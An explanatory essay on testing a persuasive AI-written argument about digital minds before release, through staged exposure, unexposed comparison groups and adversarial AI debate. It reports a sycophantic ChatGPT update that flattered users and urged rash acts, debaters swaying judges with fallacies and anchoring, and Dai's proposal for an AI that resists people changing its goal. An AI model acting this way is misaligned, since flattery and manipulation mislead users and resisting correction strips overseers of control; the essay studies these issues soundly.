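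All these limits concern harm that the interviewers would notice. Suppose the argument harms 5% of readers, and half of those cases become noticeable during the wait. Each reader then has a 2.5% chance of showing noticeable harm in that time, so the chance of seeing at least one case among n readers is 1 − 0.975ⁿ.

| Readers | Highest rate of visible harm still possible if none appears | Chance of seeing a case (5% harmed, half of them visibly) | Average number of readers harmed |
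|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 26% | 22% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 10% | 53% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3% | 92% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 50 |

The first person, who reads the argument alone for a week, can reveal only a harm that affects nearly everyone, as the drug TGN1412 did. An argument that harms one reader in 20 will probably harm none of the first ten readers, and its effects will show in the group of a hundred, after it has harmed about five people. That harm matters, but releasing the argument to a thousand people at once would harm about 50.

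If the harm never appears during the waiting period, showing the argument to more people won't reveal it and will only harm more readers.

False alarms get more common as groups grow. Suppose that in any three months, 5% of people go through a bad patch that has nothing to do with what they are reading. If the committee halts a group after two such cases, it will do so needlessly for about 9% of groups of ten and about 96% of groups of a hundred. For larger groups, the committee needs a rule based on rates and a comparison group that reads a different essay.

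The TGN1412 trial hardly needed a comparison group to show that the drug was harmful. All six men given the drug fell ill, and neither of the two given salt water did. The Royal Statistical Society calculates that a standard test gives this result a probability of about 3.6% if the drug made no difference. Everyone was far surer than that figure suggests that the drug was to blame, because healthy men given salt water don't suddenly develop organ failure. Headaches and tiredness do need a comparison group, because people on a placebo get them too. Most reactions to philosophy will probably need one for the same reason.

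### What would count as harm?

Distress is the easiest sign to notice. A reader might stop sleeping, feel constant dread or be unable to concentrate at work. But someone who becomes convinced that they have been deleting conscious beings has good reason to be upset, so distress may mean that they understood the argument.

Sudden certainty is more suspicious. The honest argument in the earlier worked example justified a rise in confidence from 30% to only 63%. To justify a jump from 30% to 99%, an argument would have to be 231 times as likely to convince readers if its conclusion was true as if it was false. It is hard to believe that any argument on a disputed philosophical question meets that standard, so interviewers should ask a reader who makes such a jump to explain it.

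The most useful warning sign is probably that a reader can no longer state the objections. Each reader could write the strongest case against the conclusion before reading the argument and again three months later, and a grader could score both versions without knowing which came first. A reader who rejects the objections but can still explain them well is in a good position to reconsider. If someone wrote three good objections in January and can't produce one in April, something has gone wrong, even if the argument is correct.

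Some readers may feel an urgent need to convert others or to act. They could be right, but acting before the review is over can make a mistake permanent, so the committee should pause the release even if their reasons sound good.

These signs are a reason for the committee to look more closely at how the argument is affecting people, but they don't show that its conclusion is false. Campaigners against slavery were right, and many of them were distressed, certain and desperate to convert others.

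A bigger problem is that a wrong argument may cause none of these harms. The panel's own members changed their minds calmly. A thousand readers might do the same, and the committee would find no harm whether the argument was right or wrong. Staged exposure can catch an argument that affects people strangely, but most bad philosophical arguments don't. The panel would be seriously mistaken to take a finding of no harm as evidence that the conclusion is true.

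### Has anyone tried it?

There seems to be no trial of a staged release for philosophical arguments, and very little that resembles one. In 2019 OpenAI released increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) described a plan to release the largest version a few months later, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the version already available gave a reason not to. But each stage introduced a larger model rather than a larger audience, and the company wasn't testing whether the model's output changed readers' beliefs.

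A later test at the same company is more instructive because a small group gave a misleading result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that the company tested on a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI launched the update because the users seemed to like it. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, but that couldn't undo anything people had already done on its advice.

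OpenAI's small test mostly measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. A panel that asked its first ten readers how valuable they found the argument could make the same mistake. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over testers' concerns, even when the measurements look good. The panel's committee could likewise let a single interviewer with concerns pause the argument's release.

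### How the first readers could mislead the panel

Ten readers who tend to react similarly are less informative than ten who react independently. If they always reacted identically, the group would have a 2.5% chance of revealing the harm in the earlier example, the same as one reader, compared with 22% for ten independent readers. Similarly, if nine out of ten philosophers from one department accept the argument, the committee may mistake a shared assumption about consciousness for nine independent opinions.

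To reduce this risk, the organizer should pick readers who already disagreed with the conclusion for different reasons, and record their reactions before they talk to one another. Interviewers could also ask each reader which step convinced them. If most name the same step, a specialist should examine it before anyone else reads the argument.

Some effects will appear only after the wait is over. In an early study of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks without any sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a later study, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but Attarwala reports that seven patients still developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived only because they had transplants.

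An argument's effects could be similarly delayed. A reader persuaded by page seven to dismiss one moral reaction may seem unchanged for months, until they start dismissing others. So interviewers need to keep following up with the first ten readers. If an effect takes five months to appear and the next group starts after three, the first ten may show it two months into the second stage, after the hundred have read the argument but before the thousand have.

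Readers can also pass an argument on, which volunteers in a drug trial can't do with the drug. If each of ten convinced readers explains it to five colleagues, 60 people will know it before the committee meets, and there will be no record of what 50 of them thought beforehand. The ten readers may also become more convinced as they argue for it.

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo from 2024, considers an extreme version of this problem. It calls a value system "viral" for a person if merely considering it would give them a more than 50% chance of adopting it permanently, and a "trap" if it is also very bad. Showing a viral idea to ten readers would almost certainly reveal that it is viral, because the chance that none of them adopts it is less than one in a thousand. But the test couldn't reveal whether the idea was a trap, since the memo points out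 that the best ideas will probably be viral too. It would also permanently convert about half the group or more.

The organizer can ask readers not to discuss the argument until the review is over, except with a counselor or someone close to them, and can keep the readers out of the decision to widen the audience. These measures won't work perfectly, and they don't protect people outside the trial, who may get much the same argument by asking the same AI system.

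The memo suggests that a sufficiently capable AI could simulate people considering a new idea, check whether they were becoming convinced for bad reasons, and flag the argument before any human saw it. TGN1412 is a warning about relying on stand-ins, because the animals in the earlier tests had seemed fine. *Living in LALA land?* reports that scientists later blamed differences between human and monkey immune cells, although that may not be the whole explanation. A simulated reader might likewise lack the particular weakness that an argument exploits. And if the simulation were accurate enough to share every human weakness, it might be a digital mind with interests, which is the question the panel is trying to settle.

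Arguments that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. One essay might convince readers that every copy of a conscious program counts as much as a person, and another that political power should match the number of beings who count. Neither claim alone would give a billion copies control of a country, but the two combined would. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment of its ChatGPT update was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic.

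Testing every combination of arguments is impractical. Twenty arguments make 190 pairs, which would need 1,900 readers at ten per pair, and there are 1,140 possible groups of three. A better trial would use the set of arguments that deliberators will read, in the order they will probably read them, and include some people who took part in earlier trials. Drug researchers do something similar when they move from single to repeated doses and check whether the drug builds up in the body.

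### Choosing and looking after the first readers

Testing an argument on emotionally resilient readers first is safer but reveals less about how it would affect everyone else. A sensible compromise is to exclude people in crisis from the first ten readers and include a wider range of people among the hundred. The organizer should also exclude anyone with power over the decision, because a serving minister who is wrongly convinced that software deserves votes can do much more damage than a retired judge.

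The Royal Statistical Society recommends a standard of consent it calls "open protocol, hidden allocation", under which volunteers learn everything about a trial's design except which treatment they will get. As far as its working party knew, nobody had explicitly told the eight men in the TGN1412 trial that only two of them would get the placebo.

Consent is harder with an argument, because explaining it fully to readers would expose them to it. The organizer can still tell them the topic, the conclusion, what might happen to them and how long the trial lasts. The organizer should also tell them that they may come to reject values they now hold and be glad they did. Before reading, each reader could name a friend who may alert the organizer if the reader seems to have changed for the worse, and write down what they would want the organizer to do in that case.

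Readers should be paid for their time whether or not they finish, but not so much that they ignore the risks. The ethics committee that approved the TGN1412 trial asked how the company calculated a payment that seemed high. The working party wanted every healthy volunteer to be insured, and any trial with even a remote risk of a reaction like the one in London to take place in a hospital with full facilities. The equivalent for readers would be a counselor they can call at any time and a philosopher ready to make the best case against the argument, both available well after the trial ends.

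A right to withdraw protects readers only from what they haven't read yet. *Three Drug Combinations for Late-Stage Trypanosoma brucei gambiense Sleeping Sickness* describes a trial in Uganda where doctors faced a similar limit. They stopped enrolling patients in 2001 after a sudden brain reaction killed patients in one group. Once the reaction had begun, taking a patient off the drugs couldn't help.

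The organizer can make the option to withdraw more useful by handing out the argument a few pages at a time, with a day between parts. A reader who felt uneasy after an early part could then talk to someone, or stop, before reading a claim that such feelings are just prejudice.

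## What can people who have not seen the argument tell us?

A staged release can show whether an argument harms its first readers, but not what they would have come to think without it. Over nine months, people's views on digital minds will change for many reasons, such as a court case about a chatbot or a popular film about a robot. To separate the argument's effect from these other influences, the organizer needs a comparison group that has not seen the argument, resembles the readers, and answers the same questions on the same dates.

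Suppose the readers' average confidence that digital minds count equally rises from 30% to 60%, while the average among people who have not seen the argument rises from 30% to 42%. The argument then accounts for about 18 points of the readers' change, and they would probably have moved the other 12 without it.

People who have not seen the argument can also reopen the question later. Panel members who accepted page seven now dismiss their old alarm about a billion copies outvoting a country. People who haven't read it may still feel that alarm and object to a policy that no longer seems strange to anyone on the panel. The government could tell them what the panel recommends without telling them why, and order a new review if, say, two thirds of them object. It shouldn't let them veto the recommendation, because they haven't heard the case for it.

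People who review the argument itself must read it, and they have then been exposed to it. With ten people per review, a group of 60 is enough for six reviews, so the group should be larger than the statistics alone require.

### How many people it takes

The organizer should recruit everyone and record their views before drawing lots to decide who reads the argument. *Contamination in trials* (Torgerson, 2001) describes a trial of counseling against heart disease in which people were assigned to groups by lot and then decided whether to take part. Nearly twice as many joined the control group as the counseling group, and those who accepted counseling smoked less to begin with. This difference in who signed up may explain some of the counseling's modest apparent benefit. If people could choose not to read the argument, the group that hasn't read it might fill up with those who already found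 the idea of digital minds silly.

The number of people needed depends mainly on how small a shift the organizer wants to be able to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. By this formula, detecting a medium shift of half a standard deviation requires 63 people per group, and detecting a small one of a fifth requires 393. A more exact method adds one to each. If people's confidence has a standard deviation of 25 points, those shifts are 12.5 and 5 points.

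A panel of twelve split into two groups of six could reliably detect only a shift of about 45 points (1.8 standard deviations) or more, but the AI in the debating experiments described earlier moved people by about 13 points.

An experiment needs fewer people if the organizer has written records of their answers from before it began, because the organizer can then compare how much each person changed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, comparing changes takes 40% fewer people than comparing final answers, so detecting a medium shift would take 38 people per group instead of 63.

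Discussion raises the numbers again, for the same reason that ten like-minded first readers reveal less than ten independent ones. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the size of each discussion group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike its members' answers are. Groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so they nearly triple the number of people needed.

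| Discussion | Correlation within groups | People per side, medium shift | People per side, small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 64 | 394 |
| Groups of 5 | 0.1 | 90 | 552 |
| Groups of 20 | 0.1 | 186 | 1,143 |
| Groups of 20 | 0.3 | 429 | 2,640 |

Naqvi and colleagues report correlations of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching at clinical sites. The correlation would probably be much higher among people who spend a week trying to agree on a recommendation.

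Hemming and Taljaard (2023) point out in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* that adding groups helps more than enlarging them. They put the bare minimum at four groups that read the argument and four that don't. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight read it. If the argument has no effect, the chance that the four that read it all end up more convinced than the other four, or all less convinced, is 2 in 70, or about 3%. With three groups on each side, the chance is 2 in 20, which is too high to rule out luck by the usual standard.

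The government would learn very little by appointing just one rival panel that hadn't read the argument. The two panels might disagree because only one had read the ten pages, or because one had an unusually forceful member.

### Who is in a position to judge?

Even a huge experiment could show only that the argument moved people, and the panel wants to know whether it improved their views. If readers end up at 60% and unexposed people at 42%, the data would be the same whether the readers had learned something important or been misled by clever writing. The readers may have lost a standard they needed, and the unexposed people may lack the one consideration that settles the question.

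In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed a test for a similar dispute. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he would ask people who are "competently acquainted with both" and, if they disagree, follow the majority. He would not rely on a fool who prefers a fool's life to that of Socrates, because only Socrates knows both.

This test seems to favor the readers, because they have thought about digital minds both before and after studying the argument, while unexposed people have only thought about them without it.

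But Mill also saw that people can lose the ability to appreciate a side they once knew. Many people who start out with high ideals become lazy and selfish as they age. Mill thought they did not choose the lower pleasures over the higher ones, because they had "already become incapable of the other". Similarly, readers who accepted page seven may remember that a billion voting copies used to alarm them, but no longer be able to take that alarm seriously enough to weigh it.

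Mill's explanation is a little too convenient, since it disqualifies anyone who ends up preferring the lower pleasures. Supporters of the ten pages could likewise say that anyone who rejects them hasn't understood them, and critics could say that anyone who accepts them has lost their judgment. A fair test of competence can't depend on which conclusion people reach.

People who have not seen the argument can help test whether its readers still understand the view they gave up. Each reader writes the best case they can for that view without mentioning the argument. Unexposed people who still hold the view then read these cases mixed in with some of their own and try to identify which ones the readers wrote. If they can't, the readers probably still understand the view. Supporters of the argument could test critics similarly, by trying to distinguish the critics' summaries of the ten pages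 from their own. Anyone who passed both tests would count as a judge, whatever they concluded.

Passing only shows that someone can describe a view well, and an actor might do that without finding it at all persuasive. The qualified judges could also share a blind spot. Perhaps which of two pleasures is better depends only on what experienced people prefer, and Mill says there is no other tribunal to appeal to. But whether software can suffer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a majority of well-informed judges can be wrong about it.

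### Testing arguments for opposite conclusions

The organizer can learn something about appeal without deciding who is right. One group reads the ten pages, a matched group reads ten equally polished pages arguing for the opposite conclusion, and a third group reads neither. At most one of the two conclusions is true. If both arguments change their readers' views equally, the change probably comes mostly from appeal, which both arguments can have, rather than correctness.

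Suppose everyone starts at 50%. Three months later, readers of the argument for equality are at 70%, readers of the argument against it are at 40%, and people who read neither have drifted up to 55%. Each argument's readers ended up 15 points away from the people who read neither, so the panel has little reason to trust either argument. Without that comparison group, the argument for equality would look twice as strong, because its readers rose 20 points from where they started while the other argument's readers fell only 10.

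If the figures were 75%, 50% and 55% instead, the argument for equality would have moved people by 20 points and its rival by only 5. Correctness might explain the 15-point gap, but the AI system may also write better for conclusions that its training favored, or readers may enjoy feeling generous toward digital minds. To make the texts as equal as possible, the organizer could have several systems write for both sides and ask people outside the experiment to rate the prose.

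How confident people are at the start also matters. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim, so an argument that takes people from 30% to 50% has multiplied the odds by 7/3. An equally strong argument on the other side would divide the odds by 7/3, taking people from 30% down to about 16%, so a rise of 20 points and a fall of about 14 reflect equally strong arguments.

The test needs more people than a simple comparison because it compares two effects, each measured against the same third group. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the effects takes roughly 190 people in each of the three groups, while a simple comparison takes 64 in each of two.

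When a question is finely balanced, both arguments may contain good reasons, and sensible people who have read only one should move toward its conclusion. Equal movement therefore doesn't prove that both arguments are worthless. So everyone should read the other argument afterward. This is also fairer to them, since at least one group began with an argument for a false conclusion. If people who have read both end up near 70% whichever they read first, that is better evidence for equality than 75% among people who have read only one side.

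The organizer should first try the test on verifiable questions. The quiz experiments described earlier showed that AI can steer people toward wrong answers as well as right ones, but nobody knows how large the gap between the two effects would be for long, carefully written arguments. Suppose arguments for true answers to hard probability puzzles moved people by 20 points and arguments for false answers moved them by 18. Readers would be responding almost entirely to how appealing the arguments were, and even a correct philosophical argument might not move them more than its rival. If the figures were 20 and 5, a tie between rival arguments about digital minds would be a much stronger warning.

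### A benchmark from human deliberation

Another approach compares AI's influence with that of a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the comparison, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss policy proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again.

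The team took results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate, voting and the design of chatbots. The team then had 4,088 other Americans rate proposals on one of these topics from 0 to 10, chat with one of six AI models, and rate the same proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average.

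About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. Across proposals, the average changes tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the association was statistically significant for both sets of proposals (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). Among people who talked about travel, the researchers found no evidence of this association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

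Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models have broadly desirable effects on what people believe. That is encouraging, but finding a significant result in only one of the two groups is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between them. Comparison with a chat about travel also can't separate what the AI contributed from what people would have worked out by thinking about tax policy on their own for ten minutes. The panel's unexposed group should therefore spend as long on digital minds as the readers do, but with different material.

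Deliberative polls brought people closer together, but the AI conversations showed no such effect. On the political proposals, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't detectably change after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though the rise wasn't significantly different from the control group's. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they couldn't confirm this.

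People liked some of the six models much more than others, rating DeepSeek's as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and GPT-5 lower on most counts. Yet the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's views. So asking readers how much they liked an argument would probably mislead the panel, as OpenAI's small test of ChatGPT misled the company.

The benchmark assumes that people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly for good reasons. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call this "one reasonable assumption" in their post for a general audience, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They also have to assume that a different random sample of citizens would have moved in much the same way. They acknowledge that somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefings, and that an AI could move people in the right direction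 with faulty arguments. An AI could also give people better information than the poll did, and the benchmark would count that improvement against it. For these reasons they don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

That last limit is serious for philosophy, because the panel asked for AI's help partly in the hope of getting an argument that people wouldn't have found alone. Suppose several unexposed groups discussed digital minds for a week and all moved toward giving them less weight, while people who read the argument moved toward giving them more. The readers could have been misled, or they could have learned something new. A benchmark based on human deliberation is best at catching AI that distorts considerations people already have, but it will make an argument that depends on a new consideration look suspicious whether or not the argument is right.

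### Idealized people in a safe environment

Dai imagined a much more ambitious unexposed group in the December 2018 essay *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. An "idealized human" might be a detailed simulation of someone's brain in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other simulated people for company. Nobody outside could manipulate these people, and they wouldn't have to face strange situations before they were ready.

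Dai suggested building an AI whose ultimate goal depends on what idealized versions of such people would conclude after long reflection. Simulating them would take too much computation at first, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. If a persuasive argument corrupted the real people, the AI might eventually become powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what the idealized people would have wanted.

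Rohin Shah, who wrote about the essay in the Alignment Newsletter, objected in the comments that people living through a situation may judge it better than people who think about it from a safe distance. Shah gave the example of Christopher Hitchens, a writer who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique. Hitchens presumably knew it was very unpleasant, but he quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself.

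Christiano replied that idealized people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. They are safer than real people because they can make that choice without the usual practical limits or pressure from competitors. Shah had assumed the idea was to keep them away from anything that might corrupt them, but he accepted Christiano's reply.

The reply also suggests how to treat a real unexposed group. Its members should be able to read the argument when they feel ready, perhaps after studying the strongest objections or with a critic present. But a real person who makes a bad choice can't be restored from a copy saved the day before, as a simulated person could.

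Dai also wanted the AI to resist attempts by real people to change its ultimate goal, since those people might already be corrupted. This would protect the goal from a bad argument, but it would also lock in the designers' mistake if they had simulated people inaccurately or given them a harmful environment.

Another commenter trusted people's instincts more than reflection. If someone's grand theory recommends killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, their gut feeling that this is wrong may stop them. That supports keeping a group of people who haven't seen the argument, so that it can't weaken their instincts. Dai replied that instincts develop in a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted far outside it. For example, if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, would it be all right to shut it down? What if you saved the game first but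 never planned to resume it, or if an identical copy was running elsewhere?

Dai later suggested treating instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. The panel could give the unexposed group's reactions more weight on questions where people have relevant experience. Alarm about a billion voting copies deserves attention, for example, because people have long experience of factions that seize power by packing an assembly. The feeling that a paused mind loses nothing is much weaker evidence, since people have no experience of being paused and copied.

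### Keeping a group unexposed

The ten pages will leak, whether a reader mentions the vivid example at dinner or a newspaper summarizes the conclusion. Leaks make the argument's effect look smaller than it is, because some of the supposedly unexposed people have changed their views too. If a fraction c of them get the full effect, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − c) of its true size, and the organizer needs 1 / (1 − c)² times as many people. Torgerson calculates that a 30% leak roughly doubles the required sample, which would raise 64 people per group to about 130.

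Torgerson argues that trials can often deal with leaks by recruiting more people. The alternative is to keep whole groups apart, for example by giving the argument to one university and not to another. This reduces leaks, but people at the same university tend to resemble one another, so the trial needs more people to be equally informative. This increase, called the design effect, can easily exceed the increase needed to make up for leaks. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, leaks would have to reach about 41% before keeping groups apart required fewer people.

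Recruiting more people solves only the measurement problem, though. To reopen the question, the organizer needs people who haven't heard the argument, and has to know who they are. Every few months, members of the reserve could write down everything they have recently heard about digital minds, since asking whether they had heard a particular step of the argument would expose them to it. A grader would look for the argument's distinctive steps and move anyone who mentioned them out of the reserve.

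Chatbots are a bigger problem than dinner parties because more than a billion people use AI, so many members could come across the argument there. Switching to another company's model may not help, since the six models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment influenced people so similarly. The organizer could lend members an assistant that won't discuss the subject. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes an instruction of this kind, for the control group's chatbot to discuss only travel. But members would have to give up their usual chatbots, at least for this subject, and nobody could easily check that they had.

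Some of AI's influence may reach everyone. Suppose all the popular chatbots talk about digital minds as if they were people, and over five years this shifts the views of both readers and non-readers by 20 points. The difference between the groups would stay the same, so the organizer would not detect the shift by comparing them. A comparison with people who never use AI might reveal it, but they probably differ from other deliberators in many other ways.

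The unexposed group's views will change even if nothing leaks, because its members will get older, follow the news and change their minds about related questions. After five years, their views can show roughly what the readers would think by then without the argument, but not what people thought when the experiment began. For that, the panel needs the sealed records described earlier. It should also recruit some new unexposed members every year.

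If the argument is right, the people in the group would also be missing an important truth, and could spend years deleting software they would have protected had they read it. They may feel left out, too. Hemming and Taljaard mention the disappointment of people assigned to the control group of a trial that offers others a benefit. The first readers' consent rules apply to this group too, and its members should be free to read the argument at any time. The most curious will probably leave first, which makes the remaining group less typical, but holding people to a promise not to read the argument would be worse.

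A fairer design lets everyone read the argument eventually. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups move from the control condition to the treatment at staggered dates. Sixteen discussion groups might start out unexposed. Every three months, four groups, picked by lot from those still waiting, would read the ten pages, so all sixteen would have read them by the end of a year. Until the last four started, the organizer could compare readers with people who were still waiting. Both would have lived through the same news, so the panel would be less likely to mistake drift for an effect of the argument. Groups couldn't switch back to the control condition, because their members would already have read the argument.

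Hemming and Taljaard caution that these trials may assume a treatment has an immediate effect that then stays constant. That is probably not true of arguments, whose effects can fade, as they did in the debating experiments, or grow as readers apply the idea to new cases. The organizer should therefore estimate the effect separately for each length of time since reading.

If everyone reads the argument in the first year, there will also be nobody left to reopen the question in the second. If the government adopts a ten-year trial of limited protections for digital minds, one group could wait to read the argument until the ninth year, just before the vote on renewal. If a tenth of its members drop out or hear the argument each year, the group needs about 165 people at the start to have 64 left by then. Those 64 would read the ten pages alongside the strongest objections critics had found in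 nine years. If most of them were unconvinced while the original panel remained certain, the legislature would have good reason to look for the flaw before voting.

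## Can opposing reviewers find the flaws before release?

One objection took nine years to appear, though a good critic might have found it in a week. In adversarial review, critics read an argument before its release, and if they find a fatal flaw, nobody else has to read it. Critics can also identify the step that fails, whereas staged exposure and unexposed groups are mostly ways to measure how an argument affects people.

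### Human critics, AI critics and debate

The panel's organizer could hire philosophers to attack the ten pages on digital minds and pay a bonus for any flaw that a second group confirms. But good critics are scarce, and they have to read the argument, so it may persuade them too. AI critics can produce hundreds of objections overnight, but someone still has to decide which are sound. If the critic is the same model that wrote the argument, it may also make the same mistakes.

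Debate could help with that decision. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Theorists have since looked for ways to keep the judge's job small. For example, the second line of the panel's argument is that some future digital minds will have the same kinds of experience as humans. Its defender might split this into the claims that experience depends only on how a system processes information and that software can process information as a brain does. The opponent attacks the weaker claim, the defender splits that one, and so on until the judge has a single small claim to assess. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that, under one procedure of this general kind, an opponent can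 efficiently find a flawed piece whenever the original claim is wrong, and a defender whose claim is right can always win by splitting it up honestly.

The proof takes the human's judgments as given, which is reasonable if the last small claim is a line of arithmetic. But however finely anyone splits the panel's argument, one piece will be something like "experience depends only on how a system processes information", which philosophers have disputed for decades. Debate can show the judge exactly where the disagreement lies, but the judge still has to settle it.

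### How much debate helps human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount the mixed results of the early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. A 2024 study found that, without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

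Later experiments used claims that people argue about in public. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical masks. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others one copy argued for a side picked at random. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% when only one copy argued.

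Judges who started out right kept the right answer only 49% of the time when the lone advocate argued for the wrong one. This is the most worrying result for the panel, which also spent its week with a single system that defended a single side.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%, but not much better than the 50% they would get by guessing. A lone advocate again produced no improvement.

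Groups did better when the researchers combined their members' separate verdicts. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. So if the panel holds a debate, its members should vote in secret as soon as it ends, before they discuss it. They should also record how confident they are, because judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time.

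Debaters can also win with tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most of the 68 debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. These tricks moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only the tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical tricks might have less effect.

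Only 30% of the participants identified the side that was using a trick, and those who did were less likely to choose it. Speaking order mattered even more, with judges right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

In the same study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Judges of a debate about digital minds have very little physical evidence to use, so they may be more vulnerable to tricks than these participants were.

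Judges can be misled even when they reach the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence can influence how a judge interprets it and what they decide later. The panel might rightly reject the ten pages but still distrust its own alarm about a billion copies because page seven was so well written.

### When reviewers already know the AI's answer

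Reviewers usually know what an AI concluded before they check its reasoning, which makes confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, more likely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI system they knew was right most of the time. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

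Reviewers who read both sides were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, which is no clear difference overall. The AI's own first answers were right 75% of the time, so reviewers would have done at least as well by accepting all of them. In a second study, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

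But when the AI was wrong, people who had read both sides were more accurate than those who hadn't. They also moved less toward the AI's answer in general, which could make them less accurate when the AI is right. Reading both sides therefore helps most when the AI is often wrong. It seems to make little difference when the AI is right three times in four, but nobody knows how often AI philosophy is right, so a cautious panel should probably read both sides.

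### AI systems as judges

An AI judge would be faster than a human one, and no person would have to read a harmful argument. Results so far are mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat a lone adviser in code, logic and mathematics only if the AI judge was above a certain level of ability.

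The method may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that an AI judge's verdict on an answer it is shown doesn't reliably track whether the answer is correct.

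Adding more AI judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. When the judges came from several models, those in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and those in a mistaken minority switched 27.8% of the time. The organizer should use models from several companies and collect all their verdicts before sharing any among them.

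### Questions with no answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, which are necessary for measuring accuracy. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. An AI judge picked the winners. It tended to choose the same side of a question whichever models were arguing, with agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the format.

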